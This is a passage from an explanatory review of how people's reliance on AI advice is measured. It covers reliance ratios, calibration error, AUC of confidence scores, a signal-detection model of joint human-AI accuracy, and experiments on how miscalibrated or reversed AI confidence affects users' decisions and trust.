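| Automation bias (lower is better) | 1.16 | 0.09 |
| Conservatism bias (lower is better) | 0.85 | 0.19 |
| Final accuracy | 65.4% | 81.0% |

Campagner and colleagues argue that odds are easier to interpret than RAIR and RSR and should give more precise estimates, because the formulas use all N decisions. The gain in precision is doubtful because most of the extra decisions are cases of agreement, which don't show how users treat advice they disagree with. Odds also have no upper limit, so a few decisions can change them drastically in a small study.

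These measures make large differences easy to see. Among the radiologists reading knee scans, conservatism bias was 6.94 and automation bias only 0.02, meaning that they rejected correct advice far more often than they accepted it, and wrong advice hardly ever misled them. For the orthopaedists, both biases were about 0.2, although the two groups' agreement rates were almost the same. The orthopaedists' figures come from seven doctors and 12 images.

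### Three views of appropriate reliance

Researchers have not settled on one of these approaches. Raees and Papangelis sorted their 22 studies by the view of appropriate reliance each used. Ten used what they call the traditional view, comparing the final answer with the advice and ignoring the first answer. Ten others used the appropriateness view of Schemmer and colleagues. Two used the dominance view from Cabitza's group, classifying the AI's influence on the user as beneficial or detrimental. The table gives their classification of all eight possible cases.

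| First answer | Advice | Final answer | Traditional view | Appropriateness view | Dominance view |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | Overreliance | Not counted | Detrimental reliance |
| Wrong | Wrong | Right | Appropriate reliance | Not counted | Beneficial underreliance |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | Underreliance | Incorrect self-reliance | Detrimental self-reliance |
| Wrong | Right | Right | Appropriate reliance | Correct AI reliance | Beneficial overreliance |
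| Right | Wrong | Wrong | Overreliance | Incorrect AI reliance | Detrimental overreliance |
| Right | Wrong | Right | Appropriate reliance | Correct self-reliance | Beneficial self-reliance |
| Right | Right | Wrong | Underreliance | Not counted | Detrimental underreliance |
| Right | Right | Right | Appropriate reliance | Not counted | Beneficial reliance |

The vocabulary alone can cause confusion. When a user switches from a wrong answer to the AI's right one, this is "beneficial overreliance" under the dominance view but simply a success under the other two.

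The views also produce different numbers. In the example, the user and the AI are both wrong in 120 cases. The traditional view counts all of them as overreliance, although these users would have made the same mistake alone. This puts overreliance at 216 of the 300 cases of wrong advice with display A (72%) and 138 with display B (46%). The appropriateness view excludes the 120 cases, which gives 53% and 10%. Raees and Papangelis also list a formula that divides by all 460 disagreements, which gives 21% and 4%. A reader who compared 46% for display B in one paper with 21% for display A in another could easily conclude that display B was worse.

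The appropriateness view better shows what the advice changed, but the traditional view is still useful when a user's job is to catch the AI's errors. In that case, every error that gets through matters, including those the user would have made anyway. The traditional view also works when there is no first answer to record. For such studies, Schemmer and colleagues suggest estimating the missing first answers with a model built from the decisions of people who worked without AI, but that too is only an approximation.

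### How well trust scores predict reliance

Questionnaires are easier to use than behavioural measures, but they are a good substitute only if they predict behaviour well. Some papers make this hard to tell because they measure only whether people accept advice and call that "trust". Studies that measured both questionnaire answers and behaviour have found links ranging from none to moderate.

*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) reports one of the stronger results. Scores on a scale of trust and related beliefs correlated at 0.425 with how often people followed the AI's advice, and so accounted for about 18% of the variation. Porter and Fealing, by contrast, found no correlation in their sorting task.

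The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people worked on an annotation task with suggestions labelled as coming from an AI. Those with more favourable attitudes to AI corrected fewer of the wrong suggestions. But people also corrected fewer when correcting took extra effort, which is unrelated to trust.

Pooling such results into one correlation would not be very informative, because each study used a different questionnaire and counted a different behaviour. For example, a person's attitude to AI in general is not the same as their trust in the system they are using.

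Schemmer and colleagues' experiment is more revealing because it relates trust to right and wrong advice separately. After judging 16 hotel reviews, 199 people rated their trust in the AI on four items. Higher trust went with a higher RAIR (a coefficient of 0.06) and a lower RSR (−0.05). The paper labels these coefficients as standardised, but others in the same analysis match the raw differences between groups, so one more point of trust on the seven-point scale probably went with 6 percentage points more switching to right advice and 5 points more switching to wrong advice. If so, people who trusted the AI more followed it more often but were hardly any better at choosing when to follow it.

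Measurement error probably makes the link between trust and reliance look weaker than it is. In that experiment, half the advice was wrong and people alone were right a little over half the time, so each person's RAIR and RSR were based on about four decisions apiece, which makes them very imprecise. More cases per person would help, as would choosing cases on which users and the AI are likely to disagree. The agreement rate can make the link look stronger than it is. If people trust an AI because its advice often matches what they already think, their trust and agreement will both be high even though the advice has changed nothing.

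The direction of the effect is also unclear. Schemmer and colleagues asked about trust after the task, so people may have followed the advice because they trusted the AI, or rated the AI as trustworthy because they had just followed its advice.

A trust score therefore gives some indication of how much people will rely on an AI. It is a poor guide to whether they will rely on it in the right cases, which is all that matters for a display meant to help users reject bad advice.

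### Long texts, source checks and delegation

All the formulas above require a first answer, a piece of advice and a final answer, each clearly right or wrong. Conversations with chatbots built on large language models often lack these. A user who asks for a summary of treatment options may have no answer beforehand, and the summary may be only partly right. The user may accept its argument but not its recommendation, or change position gradually over ten exchanges.

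Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, propose several measures of how much a user relies on a model's text. One is how many of the model's words or suggestions the user adopts. Another is edit distance, the number of changes needed to turn a draft into the final version. A third is similarity of meaning, computed for each sentence or paragraph, which also detects ideas that the user has reworded.

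These measures describe copying, which is not always a sign of overreliance. Someone who checks every claim in a draft and finds nothing wrong will keep the same text as someone who pastes it unread. Ibrahim and colleagues therefore recommend also recording whether users open the sources and what follow-up questions they ask. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, people with higher trust scores made more use of the AI's explanations (a correlation of 0.26), but those who made more use of the underlying evidence tended to have lower scores. This supports recording the two kinds of use separately, because a single count of everything users looked at would have mixed them.

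In controlled studies, researchers can also plant errors in the text, then count the errors users leave in and the true statements they delete by mistake. These counts resemble relative self-reliance (RSR) and relative AI reliance (RAIR). But unless users also give an answer before seeing the text, researchers cannot tell what they would have believed on their own.

For advice with no agreed right answer, such as whether to change jobs, Ibrahim and colleagues suggest looking at outcomes, sometimes weeks later. They would count it as overreliance if a user relied on the model and did not get the desired result. Like the usual definition, this judges a decision by how it turned out. For this kind of advice, it is also much harder to know what would have happened without it.

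Users may also delegate, letting the AI act without seeing its answer first. The reliance level is then undefined, because the user has no disagreement to resolve. In *AI, Take the Wheel*, Gor, Sung and colleagues (2026) measured both delegation and the adoption of advice in 23 experienced trivia players who competed in teams with AI agents. On some questions, an agent could answer for the team, and a wrong answer could lose the team points. Teams could stop an agent from answering by muting it for the rest of the game. On other questions, players answered first, saw suggestions from two agents and then gave a final answer.

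To judge the muting decisions, Gor and colleagues estimated how many points a team would have scored with the agent active or muted at each stage. They compared this with an ideal policy based on knowing every answer in advance. Eight of the nine teams gained points by muting, and the teams together captured 79% of the possible gain. Most muting (73%) came later than the ideal moment, often after the agent had lost the team points. Real teams could not know the answers in advance, so some of this delay was the time they needed to find out how good an agent was.

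On the questions with suggestions, when one of the two agents repeated the team's wrong first answer, teams failed to adopt an available right answer 64.5% of the time. RAIR does not capture this effect because it assumes a single adviser. It also leaves out teams that found the right answer after discussion when neither the players nor the agents had started with it, which happened in 5.5% of such cases.

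Muted agents kept making suggestions on these questions, so a team could refuse to let an agent answer alone and still use its suggestions. A single reliance figure would not distinguish that team from one that ignored the agent half the time.

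## Two properties of a confidence score: calibration and discrimination

The confidence score beside an AI's advice affects how well users choose when to follow that advice. A score is calibrated if it matches the share of answers that are right, and it discriminates if it separates right answers from wrong ones. A score can have either property without the other.

Take another 1,000 decisions in which the AI is right 700 times. Each question now has several possible answers, such as the type of a skin lesion, so low confidence in one answer does not reveal which other answer is right. The advice is always the same, but the developer can show any of three confidence scores with it. (They are unrelated to displays A and B above.)

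| Score | Value on 600 cases (AI right in 570) | Value on 400 cases (AI right in 130) |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| B | 0.95 | 0.325 |
| C | 0.99 | 0.70 |

### Expected calibration error

The usual measure of calibration is expected calibration error (ECE). The researcher sorts the answers into bins by confidence, such as 0.6 to 0.7 and 0.7 to 0.8, then compares average confidence with the share of right answers in each bin:

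ECE = sum over all bins of (answers in bin / all answers) × |average confidence in bin − share right in bin|

An ECE of 0 means perfect calibration. Score A has an ECE of 0 because it always shows 0.70 and the AI is right 70% of the time. Score B also has an ECE of 0 because it matches the AI's accuracy in both groups of cases, which is 95% (570 out of 600) in one and 32.5% (130 out of 400) in the other. Score C is too high by 0.04 on 600 cases and by 0.375 on the other 400, so its ECE is 0.6 × 0.04 + 0.4 × 0.375 = 0.174.

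Most real scores take many values, so their ECE depends on the choice of bins, and wide bins can hide miscalibration. Suppose a score were 0.75 on the 600 cases and 0.625 on the 400. It would be far too low where the AI is usually right and far too high where it is usually wrong. With ten bins of equal width, the ECE is 0.24. With five, both values fall into the bin from 0.6 to 0.8, where average confidence is 0.70 and 70% of the answers are right, so the ECE is 0.

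Narrow bins contain few answers, so chance creates gaps that look like miscalibration. If 20 answers have a perfectly calibrated confidence of 0.70, 14 of them should be right on average, but the share that is right will differ from 0.70 by at least 0.10 almost half the time. ECE counts every gap as positive, so the gaps add up instead of cancelling out. Roelofs, Cain and colleagues (2020), in *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation*, simulated a perfectly calibrated image classifier and measured its ECE on samples of 200 cases. With 15 bins of equal width, the most common choice, the ECE was consistently well above zero.

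Roelofs and colleagues found that bins with equal numbers of answers gave more accurate estimates than bins of equal width. *A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration* (2026) adds that the bias of the binned estimate becomes negligible only if the number of bins grows more slowly than the number of answers. *V-ECE* (2026) replaces the bins with a classifier that learns to predict outcomes from the scores. Most papers still use bins, so readers can compare two ECE values only if they know how many answers and which bins were used to compute each.

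### The area under the curve for right and wrong answers

The usual measure of discrimination is an area under the curve (AUC). It is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence score than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. To calculate it, the researcher pairs every right answer with every wrong answer:

AUC = (pairs in which the right answer has the higher score + ½ × tied pairs) / all pairs

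An AUC of 1 means every right answer has a higher score than every wrong one, and 0.5 means the score is no better than chance. In the example, 700 right and 300 wrong answers form 210,000 pairs. With score B, the right answer has the higher score in 153,900 pairs and the same score in 52,200. Each tie counts as half, so the AUC is 180,000/210,000, or 0.857. Score C has the same AUC because it puts the cases in the same order. Score A produces only ties, so its AUC is 0.5.

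Li and Steyvers (2025) warn in *Beyond Accuracy* that this AUC differs from the one machine-learning papers usually report, which measures how well a score separates two classes. Katzke and colleagues, for example, reported an AUC of 0.95 for separating melanomas from moles.

A classifier's AUC for separating two classes can differ greatly from its AUC for separating its own right and wrong answers. For example, a classifier might examine 100 melanomas and 100 moles, giving a 90% probability of melanoma to 90 of the melanomas and 10 of the moles, and a 10% probability to all the others. Its AUC for melanomas against moles would be 0.90. But it would be 90% confident in every verdict, right or wrong, so its AUC for right against wrong answers would be 0.50, and its confidence would not help a user decide which verdicts to doubt. From here on, AUC refers to the second measure, right against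 wrong answers.

### What each score is worth to a user

Suppose a user is right 60% of the time on both the 600 cases and the 400 cases, and treats each score as the probability that the AI is right. This user follows the AI whenever its score is above 0.60.

| Score | ECE | AUC | What the user does | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0.50 | Always follows the AI | 70% |
| B | 0 | 0.857 | Follows only the high scores | 81% |
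| C | 0.174 | 0.857 | Always follows the AI | 70% |

With score B, the user gets 570 right answers by following the AI and 240 more by ignoring it on the other 400 cases. Score C contains the same information, but the user can benefit from it only by knowing that 0.70 means about one chance in three that the AI is right. A researcher who reported only ECE would rate A as highly as B, and one who reported only AUC would rate C as highly as B.

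Poor calibration is easier to repair than poor discrimination. With enough labelled cases, a developer can measure how often the AI is right at each confidence level and change C's values to 0.95 and 0.325, which turns it into B. Changing A's values in this way cannot improve it. Li and Steyvers point out that better discrimination typically requires changes to the model or its training.

The gain of 11 percentage points depends on the user being equally accurate on both groups of cases. Cases that are hard for an AI are often hard for people too. If the user were right on 70% of the 600 cases and 45% of the 400, which is still 60% overall, accuracy with score B would be only 75%.

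### A model of joint accuracy

Li and Steyvers generalise this reasoning with signal detection theory, a framework from psychology for decisions based on noisy evidence. In their model, the AI is right with probability θ. Its confidence c varies from case to case, and they describe it by its log odds, logit(c) = log[c / (1 − c)]. The log odds follow a normal distribution with mean μ₁ when the AI is right and a lower mean μ₀ when it is wrong, both with standard deviation σ. The further apart the two distributions are, the better the discrimination:

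d = (μ₁ − μ₀) / σ

AUC = Φ(d / √2)

Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below x. A d of 0 gives an AUC of 0.50, a d of 1 gives 0.76 and a d of 2 gives 0.92.

The user is right with probability h and has to choose between their own answer and the AI's. An ideal user knows h and also knows how often the AI is right at each level of confidence. The AI's chance of being right rises with its confidence, and the level at which it equals h is the switch point, c*. Below it, the user should keep their own answer, and above it they should follow the AI:

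logit(c*) = (μ₁ + μ₀) / 2 + σ² × [logit(h) − logit(θ)] / (μ₁ − μ₀)

If the user and the AI are equally accurate, the switch point lies midway between the two means. It is higher for a better user, who should follow the AI only when it is very confident. Final accuracy is then:

joint accuracy = h × [θ × Φ(r) + (1 − θ) × Φ(r + d)] + θ × [1 − Φ(r)]

where r = [logit(h) − logit(θ)] / d − d / 2

Φ(r) is the share of the AI's right answers that fall below the switch point, and Φ(r + d) is the share of its wrong answers that do. The part of the formula up to the closing square bracket covers cases in which users keep their own answer and are right. The rest covers cases in which they follow the AI and it is right.

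Joint accuracy depends only on h, θ and d. Calibration has no effect because an ideal user already knows what each score means, so scores B and C are equivalent in the model. The model therefore describes users who have learned to interpret a score, not those who take it at face value.

The formula shows that a less accurate AI can be more helpful. For a user who is right 55% of the time, an AI with 66% accuracy and an AUC of 0.76 gives a joint accuracy of 71%. An AI with 55% accuracy and an AUC of 0.99 gives 77%, because the user can tell almost exactly when to ignore it. Li and Steyvers call this an inversion scenario. It cannot occur if the user is almost never right, because such a user should always follow the AI, so only the AI's accuracy matters.

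AUC does not fully determine how much a score helps. For the user in the example above, who is right 60% of the time, the formula gives a joint accuracy of 0.78 when the AI's accuracy is 0.70 and the AUC is 0.857. Score B has the same AUC but leads to a joint accuracy of 0.81, because its values are not distributed as the formula assumes.

### The experiment with five AI assistants

Li and Steyvers tested these predictions on 110 people. In each of 100 trials, a participant watched a three-second animation of moving dots in four colours and said which colour was most common. There were 150 dots of that colour and 100 of each of the others. In this answer-first design, participants gave an answer, saw the AI's answer and confidence, and then answered again, rating their own confidence both times. They learned the correct answer after every trial.

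Each participant worked with one of five assistants, whose accuracy and AUC the researchers had set in advance. The last column of the table gives the formula's result for each group's accuracy before advice, and these values are not from the paper.

| AI accuracy | AUC | Users before advice | Users after advice | Formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.66 | 0.50 | 0.57 | 0.67 | 0.66 |
| 0.66 | 0.76 | 0.55 | 0.69 | 0.71 |
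| 0.66 | 0.89 | 0.53 | 0.73 | 0.75 |
| 0.66 | 0.99 | 0.53 | 0.78 | 0.82 |
| 0.55 | 0.99 | 0.57 | 0.78 | 0.78 |

When AI accuracy was fixed at 0.66, people did better as the AUC increased. They also did significantly better with the assistant whose accuracy was 0.55 than with the three more accurate assistants whose AUCs were 0.50, 0.76 and 0.89, so inversion occurs with people as well as in theory.

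The two assistants with an AUC of 0.99 led to the same final accuracy, but AI accuracy may still have mattered. The group with the less accurate assistant was already slightly better at the task, and the formula predicts an advantage for the more accurate assistant. With only 21 to 23 people per group, the experiment could easily have missed a difference of that size.

### How close real users come to the ideal

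The formula's predictions are close to the results, but this is a lenient test because the formula treats all of a user's own answers as equally reliable. Participants had some idea of which answers they were sure about, and an ideal user with that knowledge would do better than the last column suggests. The group with an AUC of 0.50 did slightly better than the formula allows, so the true shortfall is probably larger than the table shows.

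The task also made confidence unusually easy to use, because participants had 100 trials with immediate feedback. In *Learning to Trust* (Li and Steyvers, 2026), such practice helped considerably. Participants judged whether an AI was right, and its confidence was the only useful cue. Among those who saw undistorted scores, accuracy rose from 62% in the first ten trials to 86% in the last ten, while an ideal observer would have reached 97%. Few users of a real system find out immediately whether each piece of advice was right.

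People can underuse good advice even when the adviser's strengths are explained to them. *Adaptive yet suboptimal integration of advice in decision-making* (Zonca, Giampino and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which participants judged the direction of moving dots with help from seven artificial advisers. One adviser's confidence was closely related to its accuracy, and another's was unrelated. The researchers calculated the best possible decision for each trial from the information available to the participant. Participants adapted to the different advisers, but they gave too much weight to their own judgement and lost a substantial part of the possible gain. They did so even in a second experiment that gave them explicit descriptions of the advisers' abilities and their own. The shortfall was especially large with the better advisers.

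Results from more realistic tasks are less encouraging. In *Beyond AI advice*, Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026) analysed over 41,000 decisions from ten datasets, including skin cancer diagnosis and deepfake detection. When people disagreed with the AI, they adopted its right answers 34% of the time and rejected its wrong answers 80% of the time. These figures correspond to the two reliance ratios from the previous section. They add up to 1.14, compared with about 1 for switching at random. Users saw a confidence value in only some of the datasets, so the result does not isolate how people use it.

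Experts can do worse after seeing an AI's prediction, although an ideal user never would, since they could ignore it. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) gave 227 radiologists chest X-rays with and without an AI's probabilities for various diseases. The AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists, but its predictions did not improve their diagnoses on average. The predictions improved diagnoses when the AI was confident and made them worse when it was uncertain. According to Agarwal and colleagues, the radiologists gave the AI too little weight and also treated its prediction as independent of their own reading, although both were based largely on the same image.

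The direction of the model's predictions is therefore more reliable than their exact values. A higher AUC gives users a better basis for telling the AI's correct answers from its incorrect ones, but the joint accuracy the formula predicts is best read as a rough upper limit for people who know the AI well.

### How well language models discriminate

A language model's confidence score can be a percentage it writes beside its answer or a value computed from its internal probabilities. Yona, Geva and Matias (2026), in *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*, reviewed published AUCs for models answering factual questions without search tools. Most were between 0.70 and 0.85.

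In a simulation of a system that withholds its least confident answers, the model was wrong on 25% of questions and had a well-calibrated confidence score with an AUC of 0.71. Reducing errors to 5% of all questions meant discarding 52% of the right answers. The system would then answer only about 41% of questions, and about one in eight of those answers would still be wrong. With an AUC of 0.85, it would discard about 28% of the right answers, and the loss would be negligible only at an AUC of 0.95 or above.

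These percentages also depend on how the scores are distributed. In the example, score B has an AUC of just 0.857, but withholding its 400 low-scored answers would cut errors from 30% to 3% of all questions and discard only 19% of the right answers. Yona and colleagues therefore recommend plotting the whole trade-off between errors and discarded answers instead of reporting the AUC alone.

Much of the evidence in their review comes from older models such as GPT-4, and tests of newer ones have produced a wider range. In *The Metacognitive Profile Atlas*, Cacioli (2026) asked 33 models to answer up to 1,500 multiple-choice questions from many subjects and rate their confidence. AUCs ranged from 0.50 for the small Gemma 3 1B to 0.81 for Claude Opus 4.6. On average, discrimination was best on applied and professional questions (0.75) and worst on formal reasoning and natural science (about 0.66).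 A single model's AUC can vary more than these averages do between subjects. Gemini 2.5 Pro had an AUC of 0.71 overall, but 0.89 on applied questions and 0.49, no better than chance, on science.

Some recent AUCs are much higher. *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (2026) reports 0.956 for a DeepSeek model and 0.937 for a Claude Sonnet model on 99 trivia questions. But DeepSeek was right 91% of the time, so its AUC depends on about nine wrong answers. In *Large Language Models Show Metacognitive Sensitivity in Medical Reasoning* (2026), GPT-5 reached 0.919 and the smaller GPT-5-nano reached 0.644. GPT-5.5 made no errors, so its AUC was undefined. As models improve, researchers need harder or much larger test sets to measure discrimination.

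AUC can also rise for different reasons. Cacioli found that it rose from 0.57 to 0.77 between Gemma 3 27B and Gemma 4 31B, mainly because the newer model correctly answered most of the questions that the older one had got wrong with high confidence. The newer model was still about as confident in its remaining errors. Between Claude Opus 4.1 and 4.5, average confidence in the errors that persisted fell from 89% to 81%. Only this drop in confidence makes the remaining errors easier for users to spot.

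Comparing AUC across tasks raises a related problem, because AUC tends to be higher on tasks that are easy for the model. *Measuring (some aspects of) the metacognition of AI* (Servajean and Servajean, 2026) therefore recommends meta-d′, the level of skill at the task that an ideal observer would need to produce the observed confidence ratings. Dividing meta-d′ by the model's actual skill, d′, shows how much of the available information the ratings use. For GPT-5, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Mistral Medium, this ratio was between about 0.65 and 0.90, where 1 is optimal. The ratio shows developers how much the confidence ratings could improve, but AUC is more relevant for predicting users' decisions because it measures the discrimination users actually get.

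Even a good AUC does not measure how often a model's high-confidence answers are wrong. *Benchmarking decision models against generative large language models on medical multiple-choice questions* (2026) tested six models that assign a probability to each answer option. Their AUCs on about 1,273 questions ranged from 0.78 to 0.90. Solar Decide had a higher AUC than Kev 4B (0.81 against 0.78), but 10.8% of its answers with a confidence of at least 0.90 were wrong, compared with 3.0% for Kev 4B. Kev 4B gave only 199 answers with that much confidence, while Solar Decide gave 1,017. A user who trusts any answer with a confidence of at least 0.90 would be misled less often by Kev 4B, but would have far fewer answers to rely on.

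Developers also cannot assume that discrimination on one task will carry over to another. In *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026), six leading models had to infer an author's age from a text. For five of them, confidence was either unrelated to correctness or higher for wrong answers. Developers commonly send only low-confidence answers to human reviewers. If a model were more confident when it was wrong, those reviewers would miss most of its mistakes.

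## What miscalibrated or misaligned confidence does to users

Miscalibration does not harm the ideal user in the signal detection model, but most real users have only the displayed confidence score. How a misleading score affects them depends largely on whether they ever find out which advice was wrong.

### Overconfident and underconfident advice

*Overconfident and Unconfident AI Hinder Human-AI Collaboration* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2024) reports the clearest experiment on users who never find out that an AI's confidence is miscalibrated. In it, 126 people judged whether photographs showed New York, Chicago or San Francisco. They answered each question before seeing the AI's advice, and on their own were right about 65% of the time. The AI was right 70% of the time for everyone, but its average confidence was 60% for one group, 70% for another and 80% for the third. Each confidence score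 was within 15 percentage points of the group's average.

Participants did 10 practice tasks, filled in a trust questionnaire with a scale from 1 to 7, and then did 30 scored tasks. They got no feedback on any of their answers.

| Average confidence | Trust in the AI's predictions | Misuse | Disuse | Gain in accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% (underconfident) | 4.99 | 30% | 83% | 6.5 |
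| 70% (matches accuracy) | 5.17 | 28% | 73% | 11.9 |
| 80% (overconfident) | 5.22 | 41% | 73% | 7.2 |

Overconfidence made users switch to wrong advice more often (misuse), and underconfidence made them fail to switch to right advice more often (disuse). Each reduced users' potential accuracy gain by about 5 points.

The disuse rates are evidently inflated because they include tasks on which participants had already given the AI's answer and had no reason to switch. In the group with matching confidence, participants adopted the AI's answer 57% of the time overall. That rate could not have been so high if they had switched to only 27% of the right advice and 28% of the wrong advice they disagreed with. The differences between groups are therefore more informative than the rates themselves, which are not comparable with the two reliance ratios described earlier.

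Li and colleagues asked separately about trust in the AI's predictions, in its confidence scores and in its overall capability, and found no significant difference between the groups on any of them. They also asked participants whether the AI was underconfident, well calibrated or overconfident. Only 29% of the underconfident group and 26% of the overconfident group answered correctly, fewer than the one in three expected from guessing. Most thought the AI was well calibrated.

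These results are consistent if participants believed the scores. Someone who believes both a 60% score and an 80% score can trust the two systems equally and still follow the one showing 80% more often. The questionnaire measured trust in the system as a whole, while each score affected a single decision. A researcher who had measured only trust would have concluded that miscalibration made no difference.

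The trust result is less certain than the behavioural one. Participants answered the questionnaire before the scored tasks, so their answers can't show whether their trust changed later. With 42 people per group, the experiment could also easily have missed a difference of a third of a point.

### Warning users about miscalibration

In a second experiment with another 126 people, Li and colleagues told participants beforehand whether their AI was underconfident, well calibrated or overconfident. Participants also learned whether their answer was right after each of the ten practice tasks, and how accurate they and the AI had been once practice ended. They again received no feedback during the 30 scored tasks.

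Most participants with a miscalibrated AI now recognised the problem (76% for the underconfident AI and 74% for the overconfident one), but their decisions hardly improved.

| Average confidence | Trust in the AI's predictions | Misuse | Disuse | Gain in accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% (underconfident) | 4.42 | 32% | 80% | 7.0 |
| 70% (matches accuracy) | 5.01 | 29% | 73% | 12.5 |
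| 80% (overconfident) | 4.42 | 32% | 80% | 8.0 |

Users trusted the predictions of both miscalibrated AIs less than in the first experiment, although the predictions were still right 70% of the time. With the overconfident AI, misuse (following wrong advice) fell from 41% to 32%, but disuse (rejecting correct advice) rose from 73% to 80%. With the underconfident AI, the warning meant that the AI was better than its scores suggested, so it should have encouraged people to follow the advice more often, but their behaviour did not change significantly.

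Li and colleagues suggest that people judge an AI as they would a colleague, seeing overconfidence as arrogance and a lack of confidence as a lack of skill. The wording of the warning may also have contributed. Its example of overconfidence was an AI that reports 90% confidence but is right 70% of the time, a gap of 20 points, while the real gap was 10. A participant who subtracted 20 points from an average confidence score of 80% would get 60%, which is below the 65% that people achieved alone. This can't explain the result for the underconfident AI, because the same reasoning would have led people to follow its advice more.

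The experiment also can't separate the effects of the warning and the feedback, because participants got both. A developer who knows enough to write an accurate warning can usually correct the scores instead, so users don't have to adjust.

### Confidence that points the wrong way

Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues (2026), in *Too Sure for Our Own Good*, report a much larger effect. They gave 184 people 20 logic puzzles with five possible answers each. A simulated AI got 10 of them right (50%), compared with about 26% for people in a pilot study. The design was again answer-first, and the AI's answer came with a high, medium or low confidence label.

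The researchers classed eight puzzles as calibrated, because the AI was right with high confidence or wrong with low confidence, and seven as miscalibrated, because it was right with low confidence or wrong with high confidence. The AI had medium confidence on the other five.

| Measure | Calibrated puzzles | Miscalibrated puzzles |
|---|---|---|
| Gain in accuracy (points) | 20 | 2 |
| Appropriate reliance | 0.47 | 0.25 |
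| Automation bias | 0.14 | 0.46 |
| Conservatism bias | 0.54 | 6.29 |
| Usefulness rating (1 to 4) | 2.21 | 2.09 |

These figures do not measure the effect of miscalibration in the usual sense, because calibration describes a set of answers rather than a single answer. If high confidence means 80%, a perfectly calibrated AI will be wrong in one out of five high-confidence cases. Fregosi and colleagues would count each of those errors as miscalibrated.

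Their two sets of puzzles also differ as much as possible in discrimination. The AUC is 1 in the calibrated set and 0 in the miscalibrated set, where every wrong answer has higher confidence than every right one. The study therefore compares puzzles where the label pointed towards the right decision with puzzles where it pointed towards the wrong one.

The bias ratios confirm this reading. People tended to follow advice labelled as confident and reject advice labelled as unconfident, whether or not it was right. All the wrong advice in the miscalibrated set had high confidence, so the set's automation bias (0.46) equals the value the researchers report for high-confidence advice. Likewise, the value for the calibrated set (0.14) equals the one for low-confidence advice. Some of this difference may also come from the puzzles, since everyone saw the same advice and label for each one.

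Participants' ratings of how useful the advice was followed a similar pattern, differing by only 0.12 between the two sets but by 0.61 between high confidence (2.48) and low confidence (1.87). High-confidence labels made advice seem more useful, even though the labels were a poor guide to whether the advice was right.

To isolate miscalibration, researchers have to keep discrimination constant. Li and Steyvers did this in *Learning to Trust*, the practice experiment described earlier, in which 200 people judged an AI's answers over 50 trials. One group saw undistorted scores. Two others saw scores shifted by a constant amount on the log-odds scale, one up and one down, which kept their order the same. A fourth group saw reversed scores, so high confidence meant a probable error.

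| Scores | Accuracy in first ten trials | Accuracy in last ten trials |
|---|---|---|
| Undistorted | 62% | 86% |
| Overconfident | 55% | 87% |
| Underconfident | 62% | 88% |
| Reversed | 42% | 69% |

With practice, people did as well with overconfident and underconfident scores as with undistorted ones. They had much more trouble with reversed scores. In the last 20 trials, 44% of participants who saw reversed scores were still at or below 60% accuracy, compared with less than 15% in the other groups.

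Li and Steyvers explain the difference with a model of how people turn the AI's confidence, c, into their own estimate, v, of its chance of being right:

log[v / (1 − v)] = b + w × log[c / (1 − c)]

Here b is baseline trust and w is sensitivity to the score. After each trial, the model changes both in proportion to how far the estimate was from the outcome. A person who starts with a positive w can correct a constant bias by changing b. In the overconfident group, b fell from 0.62 to −1.9, and in the underconfident group it rose from 0.57 to 2.5. To use reversed scores correctly, a person has to change the sign of w. People who never learned to do this ended with a w near zero, meaning they had stopped using the score.

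Users can therefore learn to correct a steady bias if they get feedback soon after every answer. The participants who judged city photographs could not learn this way.

### How confident errors damage trust

Feedback also has a downside, because it exposes confident errors. In *A Diachronic Perspective on User Trust in AI under Uncertainty*, Dhuliawala, Zouhar and colleagues (2023) studied the effects in a betting game. Participants saw 60 questions with fictional premises, so they could not look up the answers. For each question, they saw a simulated AI's answer and confidence, judged whether the answer was right, bet up to 10 cents on their judgement, and learned the outcome.

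On ordinary questions, the AI was right 70% of the time. Its confidence was between 45% and 85% when it was right and between 20% and 55% when it was wrong. A control group saw only these questions. For another group, the AI gave five wrong answers in a row after question 10, all with at least 70% confidence, and then returned to normal.

Those five errors reduced the average bet from 7 cents to 5. In a third group, five right answers with a confidence of 10% to 40% also lowered bets, but by less. Control participants later earned about 5.2 cents per question, compared with 4.2 for those who saw the unconfident right answers and 4.0 for those who saw the confident errors.

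Dhuliawala and colleagues then varied the number of confident errors:

| Confident errors | Average bet, questions 1–40 | Average bet, questions 41–60 | Correct judgements, questions 41–60 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.6 cents | 6.8 cents | 92% |
| 1 | 6.2 cents | 6.4 cents | 88% |
| 3 | 5.9 cents | 5.9 cents | 82% |
| 5 | 5.4 cents | 5.3 cents | 90% |
| 7 | 5.5 cents | 5.5 cents | 86% |
| 9 | 5.6 cents | 5.8 cents | 84% |

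Three errors significantly lowered people's bets from their earlier level, but one error did not. Bets then stayed low for the rest of the game. In the last 20 questions, people who had seen five errors judged the AI almost as well as the control group (90% against 92%) but still bet 1.5 cents less. By then, they were losing money mainly because of caution.

The bets that the study uses to measure trust are an imperfect measure of it. A participant could bet 10 cents that the AI was wrong, so a high bet shows confidence in their own judgment of whether the AI was right. Participants' lasting caution may also have been reasonable, because they could not know that the run of errors was over.

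In a version that mixed trivia with mathematics, confident errors on one type of question lowered bets on that type by 0.94 cents and also lowered bets on the other type, by 0.53 cents. Lee and See wanted trust to be specific to each function of a system, but these participants' trust was only partly specific.

### The case for uncalibrated advice

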